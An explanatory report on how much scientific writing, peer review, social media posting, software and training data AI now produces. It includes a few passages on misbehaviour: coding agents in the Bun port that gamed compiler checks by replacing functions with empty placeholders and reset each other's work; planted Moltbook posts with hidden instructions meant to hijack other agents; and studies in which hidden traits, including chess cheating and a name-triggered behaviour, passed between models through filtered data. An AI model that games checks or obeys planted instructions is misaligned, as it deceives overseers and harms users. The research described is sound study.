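To get closer to the true figure, the researchers counted papers containing at least one word from a larger group, and picked the group that gave the highest reliable minimum. They treat that minimum as the estimate because almost any AI-assisted paper should contain at least one of so many words. The estimate was 77% of papers for 2025 as a whole and 89% for December. In simulated collections where they knew the true share, the method was accurate to within 2 percentage points.

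However, the simulations did not test the projection, and the result is sensitive to it. The share of papers containing none of the words that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries fell from 17% in 2022 to 5% in 2025. They attribute most of that fall to AI, which gives an estimate of 68%. If people had picked up enough of the vocabulary on their own to lower the 17% to 10%, the estimate would be about 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues accept that some authors may be copying chatbots' style, but note that others avoid it, and expect both effects to be small. They also cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used AI for writing assistance. That makes a very high figure plausible, but it can't confirm 89% for one month.

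Older estimates were much lower, partly because of how researchers counted. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, found that about 12% more of the world's 2024 papers than expected used at least two of eight words that suggest AI use. This method missed AI-assisted papers without those words. For the same year, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 52% of biomedical papers were AI-assisted.

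The estimates also depend on whether they count papers, sentences or passages. The 89% is the share of papers in which AI helped with at least some of the text, while Liang's α is the share of sentences it helped with. If every author had AI rewrite one sentence in five, α would be 20% and the share of papers would be 100%. Holzwarth and colleagues looked at random 255-word passages from December 2025 and estimated that AI had helped with 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

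Much of this assistance may be help with English. The 2025 estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for those from other countries, with the United Kingdom at 28% and South Korea at 85%. Word counts and detector scores cannot distinguish text that AI polished from text it wrote, and neither is evidence that AI chose the question, ran the experiment or decided to publish.

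### Peer reviews

Journals and conferences ask reviewers to judge other people's work, so a reviewer who has AI write the review may be handing over more of the job. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports on the 75,000 reviews written for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. Pangram's detector classed over 21% of them as AI-generated and a further 39% as partly written or edited by AI. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes the 21% estimate as an industry analysis that has not been peer reviewed.

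*Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an earlier study which estimated that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. The two figures come from different methods, so they don't give a reliable growth rate.

ICLR bans reviewers from using AI to generate reviews, and the senior scientists who oversee the process can see who wrote each one. Reviewers who use AI therefore have a reason to hide it. A reviewer may have read the paper closely, formed her own opinion and asked a chatbot to write up her notes, or she may have uploaded the paper and pasted in the chatbot's output. She is responsible for the review in both cases, but only in the first did she supply the judgement the conference wanted.

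### Social media and the case of Moltbook

According to News Anyway, Pangram estimates that AI generated 41% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones between April and June 2026, the highest share among the platforms it examined. People presumably publish most of these posts under their own names, as they would sign a letter that an assistant drafted.

Moltbook, a social network that opened to AI agents in 2026, seems to involve much less human authorship. Agents write the posts, comment on them and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and states that there are "no human users in the interaction loop".

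People set up the agents that post on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which an operator sets an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The agent consults these files and then posts without anyone approving each message. *When Agents Talk* compares such an agent to a programmable persona and concludes that Moltbook's agents are not fully autonomous. Some operators direct their agents closely, and others probably give them a lot of freedom.

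Even when an agent chooses what to post, a person has given it that freedom. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers wrote a rules file giving one agent "FULL autonomy" to post, choose its topics and start conversations. They also told it not to wait for human input and that engaging was better than staying silent. Someone who saw only the posts might think the agent was eager of its own will, although the researchers had written that eagerness into the file.

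Agents do not always do what their operators ask, though. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that their posts matched their stated personas only weakly, and that the match weakened as they interacted more. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and objected when others broke a community's norms. Hostile posts drew more hostile replies, but the agents rarely escalated quarrels and tended to drop out of them.

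*Form Without Function* (2026) found that firm limits in the agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, while softer guidance had little effect. A persona is closer to soft guidance, which may be why agents drift away from it. The instructions affected how much agents posted, commented and upvoted, but their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted through the changes, so the paper attributes those to the underlying models. It also found that agents seldom returned each other's attention, hardly ever argued, and produced the outward form of a social network without much of its function.

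This weakens the case for treating Moltbook as a society of independent minds. Much of what the agents do outside their operators' control looks like the default behavior of a few language models. The agents do respond to each other in ways that nobody scripted line by line, which is a real but limited kind of autonomy.

The two million registrations don't show how many people are involved, because one person can run many agents and a registered agent may never post. A post also doesn't show whether the agent's operator dictated it, picked only the subject or had ignored the agent for a week. *When Agents Talk* reports that people got around Moltbook's checks to run large spam campaigns and to plant posts with hidden instructions meant to take control of other people's agents.

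## How much software AI writes

People who estimate how much text on the web is AI-written have to guess from its wording. Software companies can often use their own records instead, because many programming tools log the code they generate. But each company decides which lines to credit to AI, so Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% may measure different things.

### How a line of code comes to count as AI-written

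Programmers save their changes in bundles called commits. When a programmer finishes a piece of work, she opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to review her commits and merge them into the main version of the program. A company can credit code to AI at any of these stages.

The earliest point at which AI-written code can be measured is in the editor, where an autocomplete tool suggests the next few lines and logs which suggestions the programmer accepts. If she accepts ten lines and rewrites six of them an hour later, the log still shows ten accepted lines.

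Code written by agents is easier to track than code written with autocomplete. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics* (2026) notes that agents leave visible traces in a project's stored history, such as an agent's signature as the author of a commit, while autocomplete does not. In February 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, put Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 4% of commits on the code-hosting site GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* later gave 4.5% of public commits, or 2.6 million a week. By mid-2026 GitHub was handling about 275 million commits a week in total, and 2.6 million is less than 1% of that. These percentages exclude other companies' tools.

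Researchers can also search pull requests for any trace of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) did this for public AI projects from 224 organisations and found traces in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it covered. The true share must be higher, because this method counts code as human-written when an AI tool leaves no trace.

A classifier can detect some of that untraceable code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained one to recognise AI-generated Python functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program). They applied it to 30 million commits and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. A code classifier can make the same two kinds of error as a detector for web text.

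The simplest way to estimate how much code AI writes is to ask programmers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a Sonar survey in which 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated the AI share of their 2025 code. The average estimate was 42%, including code that AI had only "significantly assisted".

### What the companies report

| Company | Date | AI share | What it covers |
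|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Before autumn 2025 | About 25%, later over 30% | Code that AI generated |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code, subject to engineers' approval |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Lines merged into the company's codebase |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | The same |
| Yandex | November 2026 | 90% | New lines created with the help of AI |

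Yandex, a Russian technology company, reported its own figure, which Sostav published in *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*. The figure may include lines that a person wrote with some help from AI, so it does not show that Yandex has automated more of its programming than Anthropic has.

Google's 75% may be just as broad. HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*, which covers a research paper by Google engineers, describes the share as code that AI created or drafted. An engineer may rewrite a draft heavily before submitting it. One Google tool, which adjusts pasted code to fit its surroundings, accounts for more than 1% of the company's new code. If an engineer copies twenty lines and the tool renames two variables, it is hard to say who wrote the lines.

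Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considers the share of code AI writes a useful measure, because AI now influences nearly every line the company ships. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he prefers to cite the four weeks after Google introduced a system called Argon, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer. Those numbers better reflect what a company wants from its programmers, but they cover only a month and have no comparison group.

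Anthropic's executives have said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, while the table gives "over 80%". *When AI builds itself* explains the difference in a footnote. The executives' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches a product. The lower figure covers only lines that engineers merged to production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. People typed less than the remaining 20%, because it also includes some of Claude's lines that Anthropic couldn't trace and files that other software generated. Reporting on the same document, The Next Web put 80% in its headline, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the executives' estimate.

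### Extra code or replaced code

It is natural to read "AI writes 80% of our code" as meaning that people write only a fifth as much as they used to. That would be true only if the total had stayed the same. If a company now produces m times as much code per engineer as before, and AI writes a share s of it, then the code from all other sources, measured against the old total, is

m × (1 − s)

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. With Claude writing at least 80% of that code, the rest is at most 1.6 times (8 × 0.2) everything the engineer merged per day in 2024. Anthropic's figures are therefore consistent with its engineers writing more code by hand than they did before Claude Code existed.

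People may also be writing less code. Human output is below its 2024 level if Claude's share is above 87.5%, and at 90% it would be 0.8 times that level. Some people have stopped entirely, including an employee who told colleagues they hadn't written any code for about five months.

But whichever is right, most of Claude's code must be additional. Even if Claude had written every line in 2026, an eighth of that code would equal the whole 2024 output, and the rest would be extra. Some of it is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of error, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since counting lines doesn't measure quality.

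The same formula gives the opposite result for a software company studied for 28 months in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 level, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The other 10% equal about 0.2 times the early-2025 level (2.09 × 0.1). The AI label was rare in early 2025, so people now seem to write far fewer pull requests on their own. But the label covers a whole pull request even if a person wrote part of it, and He and colleagues could not see how the company assigned it.

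### How much of the extra code becomes finished software

To estimate how much of the doubling came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools. They used coworkers whose AI use had not changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the usage level of April 2026. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

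The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Most of the extra work fell on reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. AI wrote most of the code and also took over part of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

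Developers did not reverse a larger share of code changes after they adopted AI, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but doesn't rule out subtler bugs or code that will be hard to maintain. Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed change, and calculated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete and two kinds of agent together multiplied lines of code by 17.3. Commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that users can install, by only 30%.

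Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a simple version of such a model with equal weights on code and human effort, output is

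Y = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H the human effort that turns it into a product, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the people who review, combine and release the code can't keep up. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a seventeenfold rise in lines could lead to a small rise in releases.

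The bottleneck would ease if AI took over more of the later stages, as it did with review at the company that He and colleagues studied. Most firms may be less willing to allow this. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 718 firms and found that agents made reviews slower, with more comments and revision requests. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people.

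More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which could account for much of the benefit.

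### Whether AI makes programmers faster

METR tested the effect of AI more directly in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, 16 experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

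The developers in METR's study also wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected size of the task, when they could use AI. This number is imprecise because line counts varied so much between tasks. Still, a manager who judged output by lines of code would have seen an increase, even though METR found that tasks took longer with AI.

That result is out of date, since the developers mostly used models from early 2025 that are much weaker than current ones. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), and both ranges include no effect.

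METR considers even these figures unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and 2 with AI. AI helps most on tasks like these, so the trial probably understates the speed-up. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some participants. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

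METR thinks AI probably speeds up developers more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### The rewriting of Bun

The port of Bun from one programming language to another shows how people and AI can divide a large software project. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised the job alone and merged the result after 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used.

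Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the decisions as a guide. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another applied the corrections. Sumner tried this method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once.

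None of the code worked at first. The compiler eventually listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Early on, some agents disrupted each other's work with commands that set aside or reset changes to the shared files, so he banned those commands. Later, when functions wouldn't compile, agents started replacing them with empty placeholders, which removed the error messages without fixing the problems. He told the reviewing agents to reject long comments that excused a workaround, and the agents stopped using the placeholders within a few hours.

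| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Sumner chose the language, decided to convert everything at once and asked for a close copy of the old design. |
| Writing | Claude wrote the Rust code, following Zig code that already existed and a guide it had worked out with Sumner. |
| Checking | Claude reviewed every change and automatic tests checked the program. Sumner monitored the process and read much of the code himself. |
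| Deciding to release | Sumner merged the code once all the tests had passed. |
| Answering for it | Sumner and his team, who remain responsible for Bun and its faults. |

Checking is the hardest of these tasks to assign. The merge added just over a million lines, too many for one person to read closely in 11 days. Sumner compared parts of the old and new code side by side and made sure the tests were really running, but mostly relied on the agents and the tests to find mistakes. The agents and tests missed at least 19 mistakes, which the team has since fixed. One of these broke a development feature because a line that ran in every build of the Zig program was missing from release builds in Rust. The Rust program does work in practice as part of Claude Code. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy.

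AI is unusually well suited to porting software because, unlike with a new product, there is already a program to match and tests to check the result. Sumner puts the cost of the port at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year, but he writes that his team would never have spent that year. By his account, then, Claude wrote Rust code that no engineer would have written by hand. The port would count as a million new lines, although the aim was for Bun to do the same things as before with fewer crashes.

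## How AI models supply the training material for later models

Developers can use older models to write text for training a new model, answer example questions for it, grade its outputs and design its training tasks. Training material that a model produces in any of these ways is called synthetic data. People control a different part of the process in each case.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Who sets the rules |
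|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or invented text | Web pages, code or a list of topics | New documents for pretraining | Developers choose the sources and write the instructions |
| Distillation | Prompts | A stronger model's answers, or its probabilities for each next token | Developers of the new model choose the prompts |
| AI feedback | Two answers and a written principle | A verdict on which answer is better | People write the principles and a model applies them |
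| Grading | One attempt and a list of criteria | A score | A person or a model writes the criteria |
| Practice tasks | A subject area and a number of tasks | Tasks, simulated software and a test of success | People choose the area, and models often write the test |

### Rewritten and invented text

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, and the supply of good web text is limited, so developers have models rewrite it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest documented cases. The data company DatologyAI picked high-quality web pages and had models rephrase them, for example as questions and answers or in the tone of a teacher, which produced about 6.5 trillion tokens. Similar methods added about 1 trillion tokens of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token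 mix. The report does not give the synthetic share of that mix, but it would be about 40% if every synthetic token were included once.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrites each real document as an English Wikipedia article, and the researchers train a new model on a mixture of rewrites and originals. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. The model supplies the wording of each rewrite, but most of the facts come from whoever wrote the original.

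Researchers set the rules in the prompt and find good prompts by testing them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared different prompts, rewriting models and source texts by training a model from scratch on 21 billion tokens of each mixture. The best recipe produced a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

A model can write training text from as little as a topic. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens that includes such text, and other developers' open models generated some of the newest synthetic material. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 10.6 trillion tokens of training data, including code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages that models wrote. The companies behind the best-known closed models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, generally do not publish the make-up of their training data,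 so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is synthetic.

Models trained on web pages also learn from AI-generated text that nobody deliberately included, because about a quarter of pages with enough text to assess now contain some.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest version uses the teacher's text. If the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", the student learns to write "Canberra". A more informative version uses the teacher's probabilities, which might be 97% for Canberra and 2% for Sydney, so the student also learns which wrong answer is most likely. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a third version, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities at every position are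 used to correct the student.

Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which gives no quantities. The largest public numbers come from accusations of copying. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the technology company Alibaba, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

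These claims come from Anthropic, a competitor, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much of the text reached a finished model. But American agencies including the FBI have also named six Chinese companies that they say have systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data. If so, those customers unknowingly wrote part of the training material.

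### AI feedback and grading

Developers first taught models to behave well by paying people to compare pairs of answers. In 2022 Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI, which gives much of that work to a model. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewrites. The trained model then writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that fits a principle better. The researchers use those choices to train a preference model, which scores answers. Those scores are the reward in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward part of post-training.

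People wrote the principles, and in the original work they still rated answers for helpfulness. AI judgments replaced human ones only on harmlessness. A short list of principles could guide a very large number of judgments that no person read.

A grader can also score a single attempt against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether a summary names the right customer and the right sum. Rubrics let developers reward work that has no single correct answer. A model can write the criteria too, as in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), whose system generates tasks and derives rubrics for them. One developer's model can also grade another's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek used some of its exchanges with Claude for rubric-based grading suited to reinforcement learning.

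When an AI model grades a new model's answers during training, the new model can learn to produce whatever earns high scores, even where the grading is mistaken. If the grader gives long answers higher scores, the new model will write long answers.

### Practice tasks

An agent learns to use software by practising on it, and practice needs a task, a working environment and a way to tell success from failure. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), AI agents build all three after a person names a subject area and the number of tasks. The agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.6, browse existing tasks and files before proposing new tasks, because models asked to invent tasks from nothing tended to produce impossible or unoriginal ones. They then discard some of the proposals. For each remaining task, an agent builds whatever the task needs, such as a mock website with invented data, and writes a script that checks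 whether an attempt succeeded. A different model then tries the task.

Developers can use AI models to generate training environments on a large scale. *Agent World Model* (2026) used a model to produce 1,000 environments, sending error messages back to the model whenever its code failed to run. The paper notes that DeepSeek's pipeline for its V3.2 model created thousands.

A task can run without errors and still not be useful. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* found that model-written tasks often left the agent little to work out, for instance by telling it to check the logs, verify the database and then roll back a change. The script that checks success matters even more, because a faulty one rewards the wrong behaviour in every attempt. Some developers involve experts at this stage. The pipeline in *Micius-Flash* (2026) builds its semiconductor engineering environments from real work scenarios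 that experts have reviewed.

### Model collapse

If each model learns from the last one's output, errors can build up, an effect called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their finding that when developers train a model indiscriminately on model output, rare events disappear from what it produces and its behaviour narrows. UTS (2026) credits the researcher Jathan Sadowski with the popular name for this worry, "Habsburg AI", which refers to the inbred royal family.

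A normal distribution, or bell curve, is enough to show the mechanism. The process starts with M samples from a real distribution with variance σ², a measure of how spread out the values are. A new bell curve is fitted to them by maximum likelihood, which means that its mean is the average of the samples and its variance is their average squared distance from that mean. M fresh samples from the fitted curve then replace the old ones, and the fitting and sampling repeat.

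The fitted curve tends to be slightly too narrow, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true one. The expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/M) each time, so after n generations it is

σ² × (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

If each model learns from a sample of 100 values (M = 100), an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. A few chains with unusually high variance raise that average, and a typical chain has only about 13% left after 100 generations. Values in the tails disappear first, because a sample of 100 often contains none of the rarest ones and the next model can't learn what is missing from its data. In a language model, the equivalents would be obscure facts and unusual turns of phrase.

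Limited samples are only one cause of model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two others that the bell curve example leaves out: a model that cannot represent the real distribution however much data it gets, and a training procedure that fails to find the best fit.

### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

In the example, each generation discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers keep their old data and add to it, in which case the error stays bounded.

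For a bell curve, keeping all earlier data preserves much more of the variance than replacing it each generation. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that if a chain starts with n real samples and keeps all its data, the expected variance never falls below (1 − 2/n) times the true value, even if every later sample is synthetic. With 100 real samples, at least 98% of the variance remains on average, however many generations follow, compared with 37% after 100 generations when each generation's data replaces the last.

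But a bounded error may not shrink. If all the new data come from models, the error rises slowly towards a limit, as *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows for batches of equal size. Models need new real data to get closer to the truth.

Turgeman and Tirer ask how much real data is needed when nobody can tell the real samples from the synthetic ones, which is roughly the case for someone collecting web pages. Each round adds a mixed batch to the training data. Let r be the real share of the batch and w the batch's share of all the data after it is added. The fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when the sum of r × w over all rounds is infinite. Any fixed real share above zero meets this condition, even 1%. With equal batches, w falls roughly as 1/t in round t, so the real share can also shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough. Falling as 1/log t is slow enough, but 1/√t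 is too fast.

Even if the estimate eventually converges, it can do so very slowly. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the average improves about as fast as it would with only real data. Above half, it improves more slowly. When 90% of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much. About half of new English articles are already AI-made, which is close to this threshold, but the threshold was proved for data that follow a bell curve and may not hold for language.

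### What happens with real language models

Work on real models is generally less alarming than the replacement example. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained large models on one round of synthetic text. A mixture of rephrased and natural text did no harm at the scales tested, but textbook-style text written by a model showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. This is likely because a rewrite keeps much of the variety of the original page, while a textbook written from scratch reflects only the model's own habits. Because the paper tested only one round, it is weak evidence about what would happen after ten.

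Other results sound much worse, partly because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. In that proof, collapse means that adding more data stops helping, though the model still works. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term for a model that does significantly worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. Others reserve it for a model that gets worse each generation until it is useless. Training on a mix of natural and synthetic data could cause the first two kinds of collapse without causing the third.

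Developers also select their data, which the simple theory leaves out. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a model writes many candidate questions, the system keeps those that target the current model's weaknesses, and a stronger labeller supplies checked answers. Each new model starts from the same base and trains on all the checked data so far. The checks add information that the previous model lacked, so the model is not learning only from itself.

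The evidence therefore favours the milder case for developers who keep their human data and check what they add. It does not show that synthetic text is as good as human text, and a developer who lost track of the human originals would not have that protection. Turgeman and Tirer observe that generative models have continued to improve dramatically. This fits the milder case, although better methods and more computing power could hide some damage from synthetic data.

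### Subliminal learning

Training on a model's output can also pass on traits of that model that no reader would find in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) follow the original design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a student, a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They then collect 5,000 of the student's answers to questions about its preferences. When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best setting with the model's standard instructions.

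The usual explanation is that the student and teacher start with the same parameters, so training the student to match the teacher's choice of numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other tendencies. The signal seems to be concentrated in a few token positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that removed most of the effect by hiding the rare positions where teachers with different traits would pick different tokens.

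Skills and conditional behaviors can spread in the same way as a harmless fondness for wolves. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters with 95.2% accuracy. A student model trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. They also trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on that teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French, replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names.

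In one test, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They then trained student models on numbers the teacher generated, in which a filter for signs of cheating would find nothing to remove. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating trait.

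The student models always fell short of their teachers, and some transfers needed favourable conditions. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher model on an arbitrary mathematical function. The student learned part of the function from the teacher's probabilities, but only the format of the answers from the teacher's text.

The effect is also fragile. The wolf result fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the standard instructions at test time. They found the effect only with LoRA, a training method that uses less computing power because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues found it with full training, but in a model with 160 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore seems too strong, but nobody knows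 how often it occurs in commercial training.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student must share a starting model. When they did, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in a comparison group, and the median gain among these was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting values and a different order of training data, 19% of students beat the comparison group, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is usually very weak.

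A company that distils its own models is probably more likely to pass on unintended preferences than one that copies a rival's, because its teacher and student models are more likely to be related. Using an unrelated teacher may offer less protection when the training data is ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between unrelated models through filtered text, which can carry more hints that a filter misses than a list of numbers can.

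### What people still supply

People wrote the pages that models rephrase, and they write the instructions for rephrasing them. People are also still paid to produce tasks, answers and ratings, and the amount of this work is large and growing.

Mercor, an American company, recruits professionals to train and test models. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) reported in February that Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day. Later in the year, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reported that, by the company's own account, its network had more than 100,000 experts and its payments were over $4 million a day.

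Not everyone in Mercor's network is working at any one time. At the company's stated average of $111 an hour, $4 million pays for about 36,000 hours, enough for 4,500 people to each work one eight-hour day.

Mercor's revenue makes its daily payments to contractors plausible. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document reported by The Information and relayed in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, and about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. By June, revenue was running at $2 billion a year, which would mean roughly $3.7 million a day for contractors.

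Mercor is one of several suppliers. Dagens PS reports that Surge AI, which sells training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has hundreds of thousands of workers and has passed $1 billion in revenue. The reports give no total for the industry.

The experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers. Recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most people earn far less. Dagens PS gives an average of $31 an hour across the industry and $12 to $25 for simple tasks, and cites workers who described pay as low as €3 an hour for labelling data in Swedish. Critics say that talk of self-made AI hides the labour of these workers.

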